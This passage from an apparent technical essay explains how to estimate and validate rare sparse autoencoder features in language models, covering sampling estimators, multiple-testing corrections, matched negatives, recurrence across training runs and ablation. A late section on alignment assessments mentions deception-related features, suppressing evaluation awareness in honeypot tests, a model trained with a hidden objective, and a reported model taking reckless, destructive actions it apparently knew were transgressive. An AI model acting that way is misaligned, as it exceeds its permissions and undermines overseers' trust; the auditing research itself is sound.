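| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| Recombined activations | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

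If overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, splitting does better than recombination on two models and almost equally well on the third. Recombination does better on all three if underestimates are worse, because it usually overestimates. A safety auditor might accept false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous behaviour, but someone deciding which of 22 million silent features to study would lose a lot of time if every estimate were too high.

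The ranking under equal budgets is less certain than it looks in the table. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the estimate used as its true probability has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat recombination on every model, though it still did on all three for tokens that appeared between 50 and 200 times. Splitting is also slow. It takes 408 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 for recombination and 72 and 132 for the importance sampling methods.

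### Would these methods work for features?

Replacing the output token with a feature is the easy part. In an autoencoder with a fixed threshold, the feature fires when the encoder's sum exceeds that threshold, which is a simpler condition than one token scoring higher than 48,261 others. For designs without a fixed threshold, the researcher would have to set one first.

A bigger obstacle is that importance sampling needs p(x), the probability of each input, which is easy to calculate when tokens are drawn independently but unknown for real text. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to define the distribution. The estimate would then be how often the feature fires on text from that model. If the model rarely produced base64, a base64 feature would look rarer than it is in real email.

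Methods that work on activations avoid this calculation but have to assume what rare activations look like. Parulekar and Liu fitted their distribution to 65,536 recorded activations. That sample has less than a 1% chance of including a firing of a feature that is active on one token in ten million, so the estimate depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. In a test with 12 target tokens on hexadecimal text, the default curve gave an estimate at least 1,000 times too low for about one token, while a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, did so for about 11. The estimates could be worse on real text, because unusual content may form a separate cluster of activations that no smooth curve fitted to ordinary text would predict. The splitting method can also move towards activations that no text produces and count them as firings.

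A researcher could test these methods on features common enough to count directly. Parulekar and Liu tuned their method in a similar way, on tokens with probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. There is no reason to trust a method on rarer features if it gets the rates of these common ones wrong. Even a method that passes this test could still fail on a feature that fires once in a billion tokens, where direct counting is impractical.

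## What does a rare firing show, and what does it not show?

A single firing shows little more than that a feature can fire. If a few inputs activate it, they may share a property by chance. The feature may fire on similar content that the probe set lacked, or fail to fire on most of the content it seems to represent. It may be a by-product of training the autoencoder, and even a feature with a clear meaning may have no effect on the network's output.

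### Three firings on source code

Suppose source code makes up 5% of a probe set, and a feature fires three times, each time on code. If the firings were independent and unrelated to code, the probability of this would be 0.05³, or 0.000125. Even so, in a dictionary with 100,000 features that fired three times each, about 12 would look specific to code by chance. If the researcher looks for any of 20 kinds of content, each making up 5% of the probe set, about 250 features would look specific to one of them by chance.

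The Bonferroni correction accounts for testing many features by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false result among 100,000 features below 5%, each feature needs a probability below 0.05/100,000, or one in two million. Four firings out of four on code (one in 160,000) are not enough, but five out of five (one in 3.2 million) are. A feature with only three firings cannot pass, however specific it is.

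The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false results among the accepted ones, instead of the chance of any false result at all. The researcher sorts the m features by probability, smallest first, and finds the largest rank k for which

probability at rank k ≤ 0.05 × k/m

and then accepts the first k features. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 features fired only on code. The limit at rank 1,000 is 0.0005, so all of them pass with their probability of 0.000125, and about 12 of the 1,000 are false. If only 20 features had fired only on code, the limit would be 0.00001 and none would pass. That is reasonable, since luck alone would produce about 12 of the 20.

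These probabilities are wrong if the firings are not independent, but shuffling avoids having to calculate them. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "code" and "not code" among the documents, counts how many features now look specific to code, and repeats this many times. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, on a classifier that predicts which features will reappear in another training run. Over 1,000 shuffles of the labels, the classifier did no better than guessing.

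A description also needs to be tested on text that wasn't used to write it. The 12 lucky features would almost certainly fail such a test, because each has a 0.000125 chance of firing on code three more times out of three. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* divides its data by patient, so the examples used to write a description and those used to score it come from different people. If the data were divided by report, two nearly identical reports on one patient could have been split between writing and scoring.

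A second random sample is an inefficient way to test a rare feature. Suppose a feature fires three times in a random sample of 10 million tokens, always on code, and 500,000 of the tokens are code. Even if three firings are the average for a sample of this size, a second sample will contain fewer than three 42% of the time. Sampling 10 million new tokens of code is more informative. It should produce roughly 60 firings if the feature is specific to code, and only about three if the feature fires equally often on all kinds of text.

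Firings on repeated text should count as one observation. If all three firings come from one source file, they are a single draw with a 5% chance of landing on code, and about 5,000 of 100,000 such features would look specific to code by luck. The same is true of three files that contain the same licence notice. Researchers should therefore remove near-copies and count documents instead of tokens. The 5% must then be code's share of the documents.

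### Paper titles and section titles

A feature that reliably fires on one kind of content may fire just as reliably on another. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on the neurons of seven language models to find which neurons respond to each of more than 100 properties. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of more than 0.95. Yet paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations, and the rest were on section titles.

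The high score came from the choice of negatives, the inputs on which the neuron should not fire. Suppose a corpus of a million tokens contains 1,000 tokens in paper titles and 1,200 in section titles, and the neuron fires on all of these and nothing else. Only 1,000 of its 2,200 firings, or 45%, are on paper titles. But if a researcher tests it on the 1,000 paper-title tokens and 1,000 random other tokens, an average of only 1.2 of the random tokens come from section titles, so the precision in the test is 99.9%.

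In general, if the content makes up a share c of the corpus, and the neuron fires on a share s of that content and a share f of everything else,

precision in the corpus = c × s / (c × s + (1 − c) × f)

A test with equal numbers of positives and negatives can greatly overstate a feature's precision for rare content. If the content appears in one in 100,000 corpus inputs, and the feature fires on all of those and on one in 10,000 of the others, its precision is 99.99% in the balanced test but 9% in the corpus.

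The remedy is to use negatives that share the format of the positives. Section titles are the obvious choice for paper titles, since both are short, capitalised and set apart from the text. Gurnee and colleagues give another example, a neuron that seems to respond to politicians. If the negatives are random tokens, the neuron could instead respond to people in general, because few random tokens name a person. If the negatives are the names of people who are not politicians, the neuron could respond to anything political, including "The Democratic Party", so the researcher needs both kinds of negative.

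Take again the feature known only from base64 in email attachments. The table shows what it should do under three hypotheses.

| Test input | It represents base64 | It represents email attachments | It represents long strings without spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 in an email attachment | fires | fires | fires |
| Base64 in a web page's source code | fires | silent | fires |
| Plain-text attachment | silent | fires | silent |
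| Hexadecimal string in a log file | silent | silent | fires |

If the feature doesn't fire on any of 300 hexadecimal strings, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its firing rate for such strings. Even a 1% rate could produce many false firings if hexadecimal strings are much more common in the corpus than base64 strings. Suppose the feature fires on every base64 string. If the corpus contains ten times as many hexadecimal strings, a 1% rate would produce one false firing for every ten correct ones. If it contains a hundred times as many, half of the firings could be false.

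Nobody can list every kind of negative example in advance. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a neuron for French might also respond to something so rare that random samples and summary statistics would not reveal it. They recommend looking at the strongest activations in text where French should not occur. They also averaged activations for each token in the vocabulary and found that several neurons that had seemed to respond to types of athlete were better described as responding to whole sports, while the supposed hockey neuron seemed to be about Canada.

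### Suitable text that leaves the feature silent

A feature that fires only on base64 text may still fail to fire on most base64 text. Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity, the share of suitable inputs on which a feature fires, without first describing the feature in words. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that had activated the feature, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for new texts of the same kind. They ran ten of the new texts through the network and counted how many activated the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description of the feature to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

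If a feature does not activate on generated texts, the texts may be poor matches for the feature. To test this, human judges compared 102 texts with examples that had activated the feature. Of these, 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate it, 24 were real texts that had activated it, and 16 were written for a different feature. The judges did not know which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real ones as indistinguishable from the examples, and only one failed text as unrelated. So most of the failed texts did resemble texts that activate the feature, at least for features with good descriptions, which were the only ones checked.

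In a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with a million features, 1,347 of the features studied had description scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of their newly generated texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. These counts are rough because each feature was tested on only ten texts. A feature with a true sensitivity of 70% would fire on five or fewer of ten texts 15% of the time, but on two or fewer only 0.2% of the time, so the count of 23 is more reliable. Eight of the 23 never fired, but for three of those eight the problem may have been the generated texts, which began with the words that should have activated the feature.

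Average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is absorption. A feature for mathematics may stop firing on algebra once the dictionary has a separate algebra feature, because using one feature instead of two keeps the activations sparser. A researcher who tests the mathematics feature on algebra would then see no activation, even though the dictionary represents algebra.

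Tian and colleagues applied two filters that limit what their results show about rare features. They removed features with fewer than 15 examples and features that often did not fire on their own shortened examples. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled from the large dictionary remained. The test on shortened examples removed most of the others, and in the 112 smaller dictionaries it raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The 15-example minimum removed fewer features, but they were the rarest ones, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may be important.

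Low sensitivity can itself make a feature look rare. A feature's firing rate follows from three other quantities:

firing rate = share of suitable tokens × sensitivity / specificity

A low firing rate alone doesn't show that the content a feature responds to is rare. Suppose a feature fires on one token in a million, and only on one kind of content. That content could make up a millionth of the corpus, with the feature firing on all of it, or a thousandth of the corpus, with the feature firing on 0.1% of it. Only a test on suitable inputs can distinguish these cases.

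### Thousands of features with one direction

Some very rare features appear to represent nothing useful. In a 2023 replication of the work by Bricken and colleagues, about 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features had nearly the same encoder direction, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. Since the encoder determines when a feature fires, they were close to being a single detector with many thresholds, and 95% of them fired on the same text.

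The replication found no clear meaning for the shared direction. Removing all of these features lowered the reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%. A new dictionary whose encoder could not use that direction formed a similar group of features around a different one. The original dictionary had far fewer very rare features, about 7%, and a later attempt on a two-layer model also produced few. The problem therefore depends on how researchers train the dictionary and which activations they train it on.

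Thousands of rare features with similar encoder directions may fire for the first time on one odd document. If someone estimates the number of unseen features from how many have fired once, each of these counts as a separate discovery, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Comparing the encoder directions of the rare features reveals such a group without running any text.

A rare feature can still have a clear meaning. The radiology model's hemidiaphragm feature fired at 159 of the 500,000 token positions tested, and its description scored 0.97. Those positions were a random 1.4% of the ones in the training data, about three per report, so most of the firings probably come from different reports. However, the feature is about three times as common as the 0.01% cut-off used in the replication, and it doesn't show that features a hundred times rarer usually have a clear meaning.

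The 0.97 score shows only that the description separates the feature's strongest firings from random positions where it did not fire, since those were the positives and negatives in the test. A better test of specificity would add reports about other abnormalities of the diaphragm, along with the feature's weaker firings. The feature is also an exception in its dictionary, where only 288 of 16,384 features scored above 0.75. A second feature in the dictionary has the same description, so each may cover part of the concept.

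### Do rare features recur in other training runs?

Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start shows which features depend on a particular run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30% of the 131,000 features in a dictionary for the language model Llama 3 8B recurred in another run.

Rare features recur less reliably from one trained dictionary to another. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained several dictionaries of 16,384 features on the same activations from Pythia-160M. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one and measured the similarity of each pair's decoder directions.

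| Firings per million tokens | Features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

An average similarity of 0.51 is far above chance, since a random direction's best match among 16,384 others would have a similarity of only about 0.15. But when a language model compared descriptions of paired features on a scale from 1 to 10, pairs with similarities between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs above that range averaged 8.3. Many of the rarest features therefore have only a loosely related counterpart in the other dictionary. Similarities in that group vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so some of these features recur.

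Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one dictionary had a match of at least 0.7 in the others. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. Features that hardly ever recurred fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always did. The features that hardly ever recurred also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

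How often a feature fires is a weak guide to whether it will recur in another training run. Lim and colleagues tried to predict recurrence from a single run. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen recurring feature above a randomly chosen non-recurring one, so 0.5 is guessing. Firing frequency alone scored 0.61. A feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary scored 0.82, and six measures together scored 0.87. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, contrary to the researchers' expectations. These measures take far less computation than more training runs, but the study left out features with fewer than 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens (about one token in 13,000), so how well the measures work on rarer features is unknown.

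A feature that fails to recur in another training run can still reflect something in the network. Gerasimov and colleagues found that each run's unstable features, taken together, covered much the same region of the activations, although each run divided it differently. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data helps features recur. If a concept is only just common enough for half of all training runs to learn a feature for it, a second run will lack that feature half the time, and four further runs will all lack it about 6% of the time.

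Recurrence across training runs also doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful. In the 2023 replication, the rare features shared a direction that nobody could interpret. A second dictionary, trained from a different random start, had rare features with almost the same shared direction, and the averages for the two dictionaries had a similarity of 0.96.

### What switching a feature off can add

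All of this evidence is about when a feature fires. To test whether it affects the network's output, researchers can switch it off, as Bricken and colleagues did with the Arabic feature. For a rare feature, they should compare the output with the original only where the feature fires, plus a control. If a feature fires on one token in a million, and switching it off raises the prediction error there by 2 nats, which is a large increase, the average over the corpus rises by only 0.000002 nats.

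In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to features that respond to a single word and its variants. They measured how much the network's score for that word dropped when they switched off such a feature, and compared this with the drop from switching off control features of similar strength. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction with an expected error rate of 5%, the drop was larger than for the controls in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of a model. Up to about nine of those 178 results could be false. The study excluded features active at fewer than five positions in about 524,000 tokens, which rules out most features rarer than one token in 100,000.

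The effect also depended on the dictionary. In two models with dictionaries from the LlamaScope collection, the word kept roughly the same rank among the network's predictions after a feature was switched off for 96% to 98% of features, apparently because other features carried the same information. In most of the other dictionaries, this happened for 62% to 71% of features. If switching off a feature changes little, the feature may be unimportant, or it may have a substitute. Switching off the whole group of related features can help distinguish these cases.

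A large effect can also mislead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked features by how much damage switching them off did. Across five models, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. The paper traces this to a few huge activation values that put most of the variation along one direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction from several features whose other components cancel out. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with a value of 5. Together they give (10, 0). Switching off the first leaves (5, −5), which introduces a large error in the second number, even though the two features together contributed nothing there.

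When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to over 99% of the most damaging features recurred, compared with 4% to 40% without this change. This makes damage a more useful measure of importance, but the damage must still be specific to the right content. Switching off a base64 feature should make predictions worse in base64 and hardly anywhere else. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in neurons tied to particular languages. In their smallest model, switching off one French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In their largest model, switching off one neuron raised the error on French text by only 0.2%.

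Researchers can also strengthen a feature to see whether it produces the expected content. In the radiology model, this often failed or changed other things. Even for the best feature, just 11.3% of reports changed only in the intended way. Among 50 features with good descriptions, the rarer ones tended to have weaker intended effects. A rare feature that detects content well may therefore still be a poor way to control the model's output.

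### Features in an alignment assessment

AI companies now use features when they test models for harmful or deceptive behaviour. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features, along with other methods for examining activations, in its February 2026 assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's methods for the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes a dictionary for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The dictionary's features have labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

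According to the summary, the company uses gradient attribution to find the features that matter for a particular output. This method multiplies each feature's value by an estimate of how strongly the output depends on it, which approximates the effect of switching off each feature without needing a separate run for each. A feature that is inactive on the tested input has a value of zero, so it never appears in the ranking. The method also can't show features from layers the dictionary doesn't cover.

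The choice of inputs therefore limits what an assessment can rule out. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 report on an earlier model, includes experiments that suppress internal representations of evaluation awareness (signs that the model takes a situation for a test). The researchers examined the effects in honeypot scenarios, which give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and in longer auditing conversations. Such experiments can show whether the model's behaviour in those scenarios depends on the suppressed representations. If the behaviour stayed the same, it could still depend on a substitute representation, or change in a situation unlike those tested.

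Reading a feature's activations alone supports even weaker conclusions. Suppose a feature for deception doesn't fire in any of 200 independent scenarios. The rule of three limits its firing rate in scenarios of that kind to 1.5%. If the feature fires in only half of the scenarios where the model is deceptive, the limit on the rate of deception rises to 3%. Neither limit applies to ordinary use, where the mix of situations is different, and neither means much if we don't know how often the feature fires when the model is deceptive.

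A feature that fires on the expected inputs should also be tested on similar inputs where it should be inactive. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", one of those in the summary for Mythos Preview, would support such a conclusion only if it stayed mostly inactive when the model took the same actions with permission. It should also stay inactive when the model only reads about wrongdoing.

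To learn how often an audit misses something, researchers need a model with a known problem. In a 2025 study, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. The study tested sparse autoencoders, among other methods. Researchers could run a similar test for rare features by planting a behaviour that appears only on, say, one kind of log file, and checking whether the probe set reveals it.

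### What to report about a rare feature

Song and colleagues ask researchers to publish how consistently features recur across training runs, ideally broken down by firing frequency. For a single rare feature, a reader needs at least the following:

- how many tokens and separate documents it fired on, out of how many, in which corpus and above what threshold, after removing near-copies
- how the researchers chose the inputs, and how many features and kinds of content they compared before picking this one
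- what share of all its firings, including weak ones, fit the description, weighted back to the corpus if the sample was stratified
- how often it fired on new suitable inputs and on negatives with the same format, with the counts
- whether its encoder direction is nearly the same as that of many other rare features, and whether a second training run produced a match
- what happened when the researchers switched it off where it fires, compared with similar features, or a statement that they did not try

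All of this can fit in one paragraph, which might read as follows for an invented base64 feature. We examined this feature, one of 16,384, because we were looking for encoded text. At a threshold of zero, it fired on 460 tokens in five of 20,000 random documents from the Pile. All five contained base64 and came from different websites. About 97% of its firings were on base64, and the rest were weak and on web addresses. In a separate test, it fired on 41 of 50 new base64 strings and on none of 300 hexadecimal strings. No other feature has a similar encoder direction, and a second training run produced a match with a similarity of 0.83. Switching it off made predictions worse on the 41 strings, but switching off five features of similar strength did not. We have not tested it on chat transcripts.
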